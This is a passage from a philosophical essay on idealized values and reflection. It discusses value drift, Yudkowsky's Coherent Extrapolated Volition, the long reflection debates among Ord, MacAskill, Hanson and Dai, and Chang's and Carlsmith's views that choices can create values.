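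Smaller steps don't necessarily help, because she needs more of them to get equally far. If halving the size of each step halves the risk, she takes 200 steps with a 0.5% risk each, and her chance of success without checks is still about 0.37. If halving the size cuts the risk to a quarter, her chance rises to about 0.61. This might happen if people are much better at judging small changes than large ones. But some changes, such as watching the ten-second paperclip advertisement, may be so small that nobody bothers to judge them.

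The assumption that nobody recovers is probably too pessimistic. If a self who has gone wrong has a 5% chance of getting back on course at each step, then without any other checks the chance of being on course after 100 steps is about 83%. People do often recover from tiredness or anger, because they can recognize it afterwards. But an altruist who has become an egoist may not want to change back, and each later egoist may approve of the next.

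If the risks at each step aren't independent, the chain can be safer or riskier than if they were. If all the danger comes from a single weakness that Ana has a 1% chance of having, the whole chain has a 99% chance of going well. But a weakness shared by her later selves also makes their checks less reliable. If Ana is easily flattered, they may be too, and adding more of them to a review panel won't help much.

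One reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed a check that does not depend on the reviewer finding the result convincing. A supervising copy of the person could send other copies into a locked room to explore a dangerous line of thought. The supervisor would read their conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test when they denied having met any idea that corrupts whoever thinks about it. This would catch copies who knew something had gone wrong. But copies who became egoists after reading the novel would sincerely say it had opened their eyes, so they would pass.

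### Which part of a person chooses

So far Ana has had a single set of values at each step. But real people have conflicting desires, and Christiano noted that the choice of procedure can favour some desires over others. He thinks this is easier to see in groups, where early steps can shift power between members, but also quite important for individuals.

Suppose Ana wants to write a great book and be a good friend, but never has enough time for both. She begins her reflection with a quiet month alone in a cottage. By the end of it, she cares more about the book and misses her friends less, so she chooses another three months alone. If she had spent the first month travelling with her friends instead, she might have come to think that the book was mostly vanity. In either case, she would have approved of every step. In the fixed-point model, a slight initial inclination could grow into a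 firm answer. A seemingly harmless choice about where to spend a month can have a similar effect.

She might try to protect both desires by taking only steps that serve both, such as spending alternate weeks in the cottage. But this rule would be a mistake for Harriet, since it could prevent her from getting rid of her sadistic desire. Most of us would be glad if she took a step that removed it. We would feel differently about a gay man who had learned as a child that his love for other men was sinful and wanted to take a step that removed it. Both Harriet and this man want to lose a desire, and both would approve of the change before and after making it. We judge the two cases differently because we think that cruelty is bad and that his love is not.

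Apart from these value judgements, Christiano thought that even the simplest idealizations could go wrong in more ordinary ways, so none is free of risk. For example, a good night's sleep might leave the nurse so cheerful that she signs up for another year of night shifts.

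## Averting catastrophe and conflict before deciding what is good

If the nurse regrets her contract, she can leave when it runs out, but a society might take a first step that it could never reverse. Applied to humanity, Christiano's heuristic suggests first removing the risk of extinction and some kinds of destructive conflict, and putting off many questions about what is good until people are safe enough to think about them properly.

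Suppose two villages share a valley. For years they have argued over whether to graze the common land or plant trees on it, and each pays guards in case the other seizes it. The river rises a little higher every spring. A bad enough flood would leave nobody to use the land, and the feud takes up so much attention that neither village has thought carefully about trees. The villagers could build a dam and send the guards home without first agreeing on how to use the land.

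The argument for humanity has the same form:

1. We are badly placed to judge what a good long-run future would be.
2. A catastrophe that killed everyone, or left one group permanently in control, would end the inquiry or stop people from acting on it.
3. Groups in fierce competition have to do what helps them win, whether or not it is good.
4. People with very different values can agree to remove both dangers.
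5. A society that had removed them would judge better than ours.
6. The better judgement would be worth the wait.
7. So we should remove these dangers first and, as far as possible, leave the other questions open.

Few people would claim to be well placed to decide what is good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, the moral philosopher William MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

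Whether catastrophe would end the inquiry is mostly a question of fact, and so is whether competition rewards winning more than judging well. People killed in a catastrophe can't reconsider what is good, and a general who stops to ask whether a war is worth winning may lose it. But some competition improves judgement. Scientists often find mistakes because they want to prove a rival wrong, so it makes sense that Christiano wanted to remove only some kinds of conflict.

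Whether people would agree to remove the dangers depends on what they actually value. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill said he hoped to find an aim that all sorts of value systems would accept. Survival is a good candidate, since a Catholic and a stamp collector would both lose what they care about if everyone died. But someone who thinks preventing suffering matters most might not regret extinction, and someone who expects to win a war may not want to prevent it.

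People may also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a 2026 forum discussion, contrasts people who think a great future must remain recognizably human with people who think it must be radically different. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI. But if AI successors peacefully replaced humanity, the first group would consider that a catastrophe, while some in the second might celebrate.

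Whether a safer society would judge better depends partly on how fear and rivalry affect people and partly on what counts as good judgement, which realists and subjectivists would define differently. Whether it is worth waiting to decide what is good depends most on values. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will mind a thousand-year delay much more than someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live.

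### Asking a machine what humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes where they agreed.

In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. The AI can easily predict that he would choose box B if he knew, and he would readily accept the prediction. Other predictions are less secure, and Yudkowsky described three ways in which they can go wrong:

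- Spread is the unpredictability of a person's idealized wishes.
- Muddle is the extent to which they conflict, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining them to the actual person, who may find the most distant ones incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thought these problems should make the AI more reluctant to bring something about than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. This fits the argument about catastrophe, because people need to agree on much less to avoid a few terrible futures than to choose a particular good one. But the distinction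 doesn't help when there are only two options. Galaxy Joe warned Joe only against choosing the puppies, but Joe had just one other world to choose, so following the warning meant choosing that world.

The procedure was also supposed to give people no reason to fight over the AI. If its programmers gave it their own moral principles, everyone who disagreed would have a reason to build a different AI first. Yudkowsky considered what he would advise terrorists who were building such an AI and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He thought each side would advise the other to distrust its present opinions, ask what it would think if it knew more, and include everyone in the world. Each side could accept this in the hope that better informed people would come to share its view.

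This agreement could easily collapse if the two sides learned the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He recognized that if terrorists saw a world of atheists, they might be tempted to interfere. A judge might also reject improvements. Yudkowsky noted that much about America in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people.

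It is unclear whether Yudkowsky treated idealized judgement as a definition or a guide. He wrote that he could only take the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". He also thought there was probably no grand theory of morality for people to discover, so they would have to decide. This is close to treating idealized judgement as a definition. But he treated the AI's first procedure for predicting people's wishes as a fallible guide, which the AI might replace in light of those wishes.

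In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom relied on what he called the principle of epistemic deference. As EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* explains, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to it whenever feasible. This treats its judgement as a guide to the truth, because its beliefs can be more accurate than ours only if something other than its holding them makes them true. The principle also gives us no reason to adopt a superintelligence's aims. A paperclip maximizer might know exactly how to cure malaria, but it would be a mistake to let it run a hospital, because its goal is to make paperclips.

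Christiano would leave more of the thinking to people. In a reply under *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a forum question about the Alignment Research Center's plans, he wrote that he would be happy if AI gave people time, space and safety to work out what they want and kept their options open. He did not see AI alignment as a substitute for people deciding how to reflect and what to value, and every proposal he had seen for replacing the normal process of moral deliberation seemed really bad to him. He also wanted people to decide when and how AI would take part in that process, rather than rush to deploy it for fear of falling behind competitors.

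Christiano was answering someone who worried that some people sincerely want to hurt others to get ahead, and would resist any attempt to change them. Time, space and a helpful AI might make these people more dangerous. Someone would have to stop them, and so would have to decide what counts as harm before people had finished reflecting.

This protection might require a great deal of power. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, one participant wanted an AI that made people on Earth better off and left them free to decide later whether to use the rest of the universe. Dai asked how it would stop people from wasting the universe's resources or running private simulations of hell. The participant came to think the AI would need power over people, though not over the whole universe.

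Dai also objected that under designs like Christiano's 2012 procedure, the AI would apparently have to become extremely powerful before it could answer philosophical questions, so nobody could test it safely. Christiano's later wish for an AI that gives people time and safety avoids some of this problem. Such an AI could protect people without knowing what they will eventually value, though it would already have to understand what safety is.

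### A long reflection

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) recommended that humanity do the reflecting itself, as the second of three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of permanently losing its long-term potential is low and stays low. It would then spend a long time working out what it truly wants, which Ord called the Long Reflection, and only after that try to achieve its potential. Before taking any bold step that might determine much of the future, such as redesigning human biology, people should be confident about the broad shape of their goal, though they would not have to settle every moral question.

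Security has to last if people are going to reflect for centuries. *What is existential security*, a forum post about Ord's book, points out that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually if the risk never falls. The risk adds up, as it did over Ana's daily steps. At 1 in 1,000 per year, humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

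MacAskill described similar stages in 2018. Humanity would reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then build a society that could reflect as much as possible and keep many options open, perhaps for a million years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he presented a long reflection as an ideal and warned against locking in one set of values too early. In 2026 he published an essay on "viatopia", his term for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. Viatopia is a broader aim than the long reflection, since a society might be able to guide itself this way without a long pause.

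Ord and MacAskill treat reflection as a guide. In a later discussion, Ord wrote that if people removed the traps and gave the process long enough, they "should get there". That would be an odd hope if wherever they ended up was correct by definition. A subjectivist could share it only if people's present values already determined the destination, at least roughly.

### Would people come to agree?

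*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. This need not make a great future unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. Much therefore depends on whether people will try to find out what is good and then aim for it. Even if they try, a million years of reflection might leave them as divided as they are now.

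Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on the right values and act on them. If some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes, the truth about what is good may be so alien that it doesn't move people, just as Joe might learn that the patterns of light were best and still want the puppies. If nothing is independently good, people who start from very different values are unlikely to end up with the same highly specific values. Both arguments are plausible but untested, because nobody has observed a society that reflected in safety for a thousand years.

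Partial agreement might be enough if people can trade. Suppose one group gets 90 points of value from controlling the resources near Earth and 10 from controlling those in distant galaxies, and a second group gets the reverse. If they split both equally, each group gets 50 points. If the first group takes everything nearby and the second takes everything far away, each gets 90 without having to change its mind about what is good.

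Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trades could let a minority who care about the good secure most of what matters. But they also warn that someone could threaten to create something terrible unless others paid to prevent it, and people who cared most about preventing suffering would be the easiest to extort. These threats could wipe out the gains from trade or leave everyone worse off. So even if people never agree about what is good, they have a reason to prevent extortion and other destructive conflict early.

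### Who gains from the first steps

Christiano noted that in everyday life, early steps can shift power between groups. In the valley, whoever controls the dam's gates can flood the fields below. If the upper village appoints the gatekeeper, it may gain enough power over the lower village to decide the argument about the common before the two sides discuss it.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argued that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or a single dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But creating either would be the sort of momentous decision that the Long Reflection should consider. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes a more general objection, that people constantly have to trade reducing risk against keeping their moral options open. If so, it may not make sense to treat security and reflection as separate stages.

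Ord hoped to avoid most of this problem by limiting binding international rules to those needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He thought a politically uniform world state might make catastrophe more likely, for instance by fixing bad values permanently. His answer is reasonable for dangers that a few inspectors could detect, but it works less well if many people could cause a catastrophe with easily hidden equipment.

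Yudkowsky tried to deal with power by giving the AI's programmers no more influence than anyone else. If someone advised him to hand the world to a particular person, he would delete the adviser's own name before reading the advice. He also wanted one process for all of humanity instead of one for each person. A joint process could always decide to give everyone their own, but people with separate processes could never correct a mistake in the rules for how they affected one another.

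Yudkowsky gave the example of infants. If an AI worked out each infant's wishes without considering anyone else's, it might conclude that a six-month-old had no wish to become an ordinary adult, and help it become something quite different. He expected most people to find this terrible, but he wanted idealized humanity to decide. A small group with unusual values must therefore hope that the majority will respect them. He accepted that handing the decision to humanity was itself a decision, and that the programmers' choice of a starting procedure could greatly change the final values.

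Removing the dangers always has some effect on who has power, but people can choose steps that have less effect or are easier to undo. The two villages could put two locks on the gates and keep one key each, although one stubborn keyholder could then keep the gates shut in a flood.

### Status and rivalry

Carlsmith's ghostly self could lose interest in its own status because it had left society. But the members of a society still live among each other, so they will still want to impress and outrank one another.

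In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that humanity has deeper problems than a lack of time to think. In Dai's view, human morality is in practice a kind of status game that discourages careful philosophy in most places. People also care a great deal about power and status, which one person can gain only if someone else loses. Even a rich and peaceful society couldn't give everyone the highest rank, and its members might have more time to compete for it.

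An idealized society could try to remove these desires, direct them into harmless contests, or let them influence the result. To choose among these options, people would already have to judge which motives are worth keeping. One commenter warned that status and power may be what gets most people to do anything. Dai also thought that talking openly about status might make people more competitive and less altruistic, at least in the short run. A society might do better to reward useful behaviour with prestige, for example by honouring people who find mistakes in their own side's arguments.

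Dai also disagrees with Ord about the order of the stages, and thinks humanity can make itself secure only after it has largely corrected its flaws. Even if it eliminated every other risk, people might become overconfident and stop reflecting too soon, or drift towards values that competent reflection would reject. In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord agreed with Dai about many of the flaws, but still thought people should deal with the immediate dangers and build good defences before settling down to think. He expected most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He would also avoid a formal structure for reflection, partly because he thought it might make it easier to get stuck.

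Both base much of their hope on the moral progress of the last few thousand years, although Dai finds it mysterious. Another commenter thought technology explained the progress, because machines had made slaves less useful and video had made it more rewarding to look kind in public. The commenter thought the treatment of animals showed that people themselves had not changed much. If that is right, a safe and rich society may behave better than ours without judging any better. People can also easily mistake any change that led to their own values for progress. But enslaved people did not need our values to know that slavery was terrible for them, so at least some of the progress seems real.

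### Could the pause become permanent?

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argued that a long reflection might be worse than the dangers it is meant to avert. In his view, people's small choices often add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than the cooperation needed to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up under it might come to regard a static society as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group might be able to keep it going forever.

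Ord later called this a straw man. He and MacAskill wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading throughout the galaxy, not to ban all new technologies until people proved them safe or finished reflecting. This answers much of Hanson's objection, but people would still have to enforce even a ban on a few technologies for a long time and decide when to lift it.

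It is also hard to say which steps are too radical. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of his criticism, one participant suggested permitting changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as reversal remained possible in principle. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that if we allowed reversal to be difficult enough, it wasn't clear that anything except total extinction was irreversible. Another participant thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding any treatment that let people live beyond 120.

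Other participants argued that the alternatives were worse, and that humans had lived through tens of thousands of years with little technological change. That history suggests a static society is possible, but it does little to show that one wouldn't last too long. Hanson apparently preferred even an unregulated economy of brain emulations, people whose minds run on computers, to an eternal reflection. So the dispute is partly about which futures are bad, a question people were supposed to settle during the reflection.

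A long debate could also end in conformity if everyone adopted whichever ideas spread best. Ord recognized that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, but he thought rigorous debate would make truth count for more. MacAskill noted in 2022 that a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. For instance, it might permanently protect free speech and people's right to leave one community for another.

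We could prevent a small group from extending the pause forever by making each ban expire after 20 years unless most countries renewed it. But then countries that hoped to profit from a dangerous technology could end the pause by refusing to renew. Any such rule makes it easier either to end a ban too soon or to keep it too long. It seems better to risk keeping it too long if superintelligence might kill everyone, but it may not be if the ban is delaying a cure for a common disease.

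### Wrongs that cannot wait

The argument for reflection concerns questions that we are badly placed to answer, and some moral questions are not like that. The exhausted nurse could still see that it was wrong to kick her neighbour's dog, and we can already see that it is bad for children to starve. So the argument is no reason to delay helping people who are starving or unjustly imprisoned, who can't wait a thousand years for philosophers to finish.

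One participant in the discussion of Dai's post suggested starting with changes that almost everyone agrees are not unethical, such as ending poverty, reversing climate change, and replacing factory-farmed meat with equally tasty plants, but wondered whether the last would pass the test. If everyone has to agree, people who profit from a wrong can keep it going by defending it. Slaveholders in 1800 would certainly have objected to abolition. Yudkowsky expected some practice we now consider normal to eventually horrify us just as slavery does.

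So widespread agreement can't be the only test. When a wrong is serious and its victims object, people have good reason to act on their own confident judgement, even if others disagree. Ending such a wrong may also put a society in a better position to judge what is good. Freed slaves, for example, can speak, write and vote, and they can correct errors that their former owners had reasons not to notice.

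People must still choose when urgent needs and long-run safety compete for the same money, or when a cautious rule delays something useful. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its possible future. But many people can die during a delay that is short compared with that whole future. If a disease kills a million people a year, a ten-year delay in finding a cure means ten million more deaths. Whether to accept such a delay depends on how much we owe to people alive now compared with people who might live later, and we have to act on some answer before the reflection can begin.

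## When to stop deferring and choose

Even someone with unlimited time would eventually get little from asking what her idealized self would think. In his comment on *On the limits of idealized values*, Christiano expected the heuristic to stop being useful after a few steps, once she had fixed the most urgent problems in her situation. She would then have to decide which further idealizations are best, and eventually what is good.

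Suppose the nurse has slept properly, talked to her friend who left nursing, and worked a month of day shifts. She now knows that she is good at her job, that her patients need her, and that the work leaves her no time for the choir she used to love. A better-informed version of her would know the same things in more detail and might find the decision just as hard.

Early repairs such as sleep were easy to choose because they didn't favour either answer. But a month of singing would probably make her care more about music, and a month on a children's ward more about nursing. She can't tell which of these experiences would make her a better judge without deciding how much music and nursing matter, which is the question she wanted the better judge to answer.

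The earlier model of waiting also shows why the heuristic loses value. If the nurse can fall back on her present judgement, deferring improves her prospects by *s*(*q* − *p*) − *c*. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.05, as before, and three successive steps would raise her chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.78, then to 0.81. The first step is worth 0.13, the second 0.022 and the third −0.023, so she should stop after two. This calculation requires a right answer. If she is torn between two things she cares about, and nothing in her attitudes or outside them settles the conflict, there is no right answer and she can't give *q* a value.

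Several signs suggest that a person has reached this point:

- She can't think of any fact or experience that might change her mind.
- The improved selves she trusts most give conflicting advice, and she trusts them equally.
- Every further improvement she considers would favour one side of the question.
- When she explains why she is waiting, she talks about her fear of being wrong and no longer about anything she hopes to learn.

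Gloor discusses this fear in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. Someone may put off forming moral views because they all feel a bit arbitrary, but that feeling may never go away unless she gets into the habit of forming them. Because she has never practised, she assumes she is far from understanding her options, so she keeps waiting. Gloor thinks waiting is more reasonable if she has tried to form an opinion and still feels unsure, or if she suspects that her picture of the options is badly incomplete.

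He compares moral views to mountains. A person facing a wall of fog has reason to keep reflecting until it clears. A person who sees several separate mountains, but would find it arbitrary to pick one, also has nothing to lose by reflecting further, and what she sees may turn out to be the outskirts of a single huge mountain. Only someone who has already adopted one of the views as her own would give something up by returning to open-minded reflection.

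### Conforming and creating

Carlsmith thinks many idealizing subjectivists want to talk about value much as realists do. They treat every decision as an attempt to match a standard, in their case what an idealized self would think. He calls this approach passive. Its weakness is that a woman who became her idealized self would still be looking for someone to copy. Carlsmith concludes that some choices have to create a person's values instead of conforming to them. He expects people to need such choices throughout their reflection, not just at the end when they have all the information.

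A defender of the definition might reply that a person's character already determines her idealized values, so she only has to work out what they are. Carlsmith allows that this may be true of some people, or even of everyone, but he thinks a person could still reject those values.

He took the terms "passive" and "active" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, though he warned that he might not mean quite what she does. Chang's *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021) begins with the usual view that being rational mainly means recognizing reasons and responding to them appropriately. She calls this the Passivist View because it implies that all our reasons are given to us. She explores an alternative, the Activist View, on which we can also create reasons.

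In Chang's main example, someone's talent for numbers is a reason to become an accountant. Some philosophers would explain this by the value of an accounting career for someone with that talent, and others by the person's desire to work with numbers. Chang thinks the reason is given in both cases, because we can't control our desires at will. If someone offered you a million dollars to want to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake, you couldn't simply decide to want to eat it. She lists Brandt, Railton, Smith and Sobel among those who trace reasons to desires. By her classification, some of the best-known defenders of idealized desires hold a passive view.

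Chang (2013) suggests that you can make your talent a reason to become an accountant by committing yourself to its being one. She compares this to inventing a word. You can stipulate that "corisplay" means the sound of leaves rustling in the wind, and it will mean that for you. If you later misuse the word, you have only broken a rule of your own game. But when you commit yourself to treating your talent as a reason, you put yourself behind it, and others can criticize you as irrational if you then ignore it. Someone with the same talents and desires who made no such commitment would have less reason to become an accountant. Nothing forces you to make the commitment, because on her view a reason comes from what the will is free to will, not from what a rational will must will.

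Chang argues for this view by asking how people get into the situations in which they choose. A student on a couch could be deciding between reading and coffee, between giving to Oxfam and volunteering abroad, or between a film and a party. Values such as autonomy and well-being may make each of these a reasonable choice to face, without favouring any of them. If all our reasons were given to us, as the Passivist View holds, there would be nothing wrong with a machine picking at random which of these choices each of us faced at every moment of our lives. Chang finds this deeply unsatisfying. She thinks we make ourselves into particular kinds of people by committing ourselves to some situations and not others.

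The machine illustrates well what would be wrong with a life of random picks, but it doesn't show that commitments create reasons. A passivist could say that the student's life is her own because she chose it, whether or not choosing it gave her an extra reason. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that a power to create reasons by willing them seems mysterious. She argues that we can't adequately explain it by appealing to the norms of a practice, to principles, or to human interests and values.

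Carlsmith's position is in one way harder to defend than Chang's. Chang favours a mixed view, on which people create some reasons and facts about value give them others. A man who committed himself to murder would therefore still have reasons not to do it, because those facts would supply them. Carlsmith can't give this answer, because he doubts that there are independent facts about value. Chang also distinguishes her view from existentialism, which she takes to deny that we have any reasons before we choose. Carlsmith, however, thinks subjectivism needs to be more like existentialism than people usually admit.

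### Rejecting an idealized self

Carlsmith's friend feared that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, and seemed to assume that he would then have to accept Voldemort's values. Carlsmith replies that the friend can refuse. If he would become a Voldemort under conditions he might have thought ideal, that is just another fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. He can reject those values and the parts of himself that would lead to them, however strong those parts are. Carlsmith admits that some of the alternatives may be difficult or impossible.

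The friend would still want to know this fact about himself. A man who learns that he becomes violent when he drinks doesn't have to adopt his drunken opinions, but he has a good reason to stop drinking. Similarly, if great knowledge and power would make the friend cruel, he has a reason to avoid them or to let others keep him in check.

However, people we would rather see improve can also reject their idealized selves. Suppose a contented bully learns that his idealized self would be gentle, and wants nothing to do with that man. If Carlsmith's friend can reject a cruel idealized self, it is hard to see why the bully can't reject a kind one.

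Carlsmith thinks people who already value something can make mistakes about how to get it. Alfred would make such a mistake if he rejected his idealized self to avoid hearing that his puppy is a robot, since he wants to make a conscious animal happy. Harriet would go against one of her own wishes if she rejected an idealized self without her sadistic desire. But the bully may have no wish that counts in favour of gentleness. A realist can still say he is wrong. A subjectivist can condemn him and try to stop him, but can't say he has made a mistake by his own values.

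### The ghost civilization

An idealized self may gradually become strange without becoming a monster. Carlsmith's ghostly self starts out as little more than a patient observer. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

Carlsmith then imagines giving the ghost its own realm, with any technology it wants. It can copy itself, bring in people from the past and future, and create new creatures. Some of the copies try altering their own minds, while others watch for signs that this is going wrong. Together they can build a parliament, a galaxy-sized brain or a civilization. When they have done as much of this as they like, they tell Carlsmith what they value.

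If the ghosts' report determined what was valuable relative to him, he would have to worry whether slightly different ghosts would have reported something else, and whether these ones had checked their work enough. So he treats them as advisers. Early on, he is strongly inclined to defer to them. As they explore things he can't understand, he still wishes them well but becomes less confident in their values. Eventually, even the question of whether they have gone wrong starts to fade. He could decide whether to put their values above his own, but he would be creating an answer more than discovering one.

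The ghosts never bind him, even at the beginning, when he defers because he chooses to trust them. He could also choose to defer to civilizations that did not develop from him. The ghosts' descent from him may make them easier to trust, but it doesn't give them authority over him.

One reader objected that Carlsmith can't choose his advisers from a neutral position. Different councils of ghosts would lead him to different decisions, as would different ways of consulting them, and he will end up with whichever ghosts he happens to get. The reader thought Carlsmith would have to accept this element of chance as well as his own responsibility. Carlsmith replied that he hadn't meant the ghosts to solve the problem of disagreement. He meant that taking responsibility for a decision is different from needing a particular set of ghosts to have already defined the right answer. This seems right,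 but if chance helped shape his choice, the choice isn't wiser than the ghosts' advice just because it is his own.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

If a choice doesn't have to match any standard, it can't be mistaken, but it may seem as arbitrary as taking one of two identical tins of soup. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out answer to this, though he points out that people are indifferent when picking between identical things but not when making a creative choice.

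The nurse must care about what she is choosing before she chooses it. Caring about the result afterwards is not enough, since a man brainwashed into loving paperclips will do that too. She meets this condition because her patients and her music already matter to her. If she commits to nursing, she has a reason to do so, and her choice is arbitrary only in that she had an equally good reason to leave.

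Gloor makes a similar point about athletic fitness. Someone can train for the body of an ideal marathon runner while knowing that other people think of fitness in terms of sprinting, and neither has to be mistaken. The comparison is less reassuring when a choice affects others. For example, someone's decision about how much animal suffering matters may also determine what happens to the animals.

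The nurse can still be wrong about the facts, for instance if she doesn't know that the hospital is about to close. She can also fail by the standard her choice sets, as when she has committed to staying with dying patients but leaves early. But that standard means little if she can cancel the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient, and it is unclear why she should need a reason to cancel a commitment she made without needing one.

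A realist might say that the nurse has simply stopped inquiring. A juror who is unsure whether a defendant is guilty can't make him guilty by committing herself to a verdict. Chang, in *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, suggests the Passivist View rests on the mistaken assumption that questions about what we have reason to do are fundamentally like questions about other facts. If she is right, the comparison with the juror fails. But a realist would say that value is like guilt in this respect, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think so.

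The juror has to vote eventually, and a realist nurse also has to decide whether to stay or leave. She can treat her decision as her best guess and keep looking for evidence that it was wrong. Someone who thinks she made the answer right by choosing it has less reason to keep looking, so the realist is right to see a danger in that view.

A commenter on *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* had a similar worry. The commenter asked how anyone could safely form moral convictions while so confused about consciousness, and preferred to wait for technology that might make people more intelligent. The commenter also didn't see how a conviction could survive a persuasive argument unless people somehow prevented themselves from changing their minds. Gloor replied that having a conviction is little more than being very confident that you won't change your mind, and that people who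 are sure they will never like beetroot occasionally come to like it. If he is right, the nurse can commit herself to nursing and still listen to anyone who thinks she has made a mistake.

### Passing the question on

A person could put off choosing and keep passing hard questions to a version of herself with more time to think. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that this version might pass them on again.

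Carlsmith recommends something similar for humanity. *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023) presents his "wisdom longtermism", the idea that we should aim for a wise and capable civilization that can answer questions we can't, such as how to compare actions if the universe is infinite. Carlsmith thinks our usual ethical theories would then give wrong answers or hardly any. He borrows a comparison from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which someone digging a hole may wonder whether it is worth carrying on when a bulldozer is on its way. He would rather concentrate on decisions we have to make now and might later regret.

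This is compatible with his view that people must choose, because he is choosing to defer and can say what later people will probably have that he lacks. The bulldozer comparison also suggests that passing a question on makes sense only if someone will take it up later, they will be better at answering that particular question, and nobody needs the answer before then. For example, a doctor can sensibly leave a puzzling X-ray for the specialist who comes in on Monday if the patient is in no danger.

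Leaving a question to your later self is evasion if that self will have nothing new to go on, or if the delay will settle the matter. Suppose a man puts off deciding whether to forgive his father until he is older and wiser. He already knows what his father did and has thought it over many times. His father is 88 and in a nursing home. If his father dies first, the son will in effect have decided against a reconciliation without admitting it.

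Gloor argues that someone who puts off forming her values until she can reflect under better conditions has chosen to be a person who trusts that reflection more than her present moral intuitions. Deferring may suit someone whose views are still vague, but someone with firm convictions has more to lose, especially if she doubts she could protect them from changes she wouldn't want.

People can make evasion harder by saying in advance what they are waiting for and when they will decide. Suppose the nurse had said she would make up her mind in April, after a month of day shifts. If April comes and she thinks of a still wiser version of herself who ought to decide, she should ask what that version would know that she doesn't. If she can't think of anything, she should decide herself.
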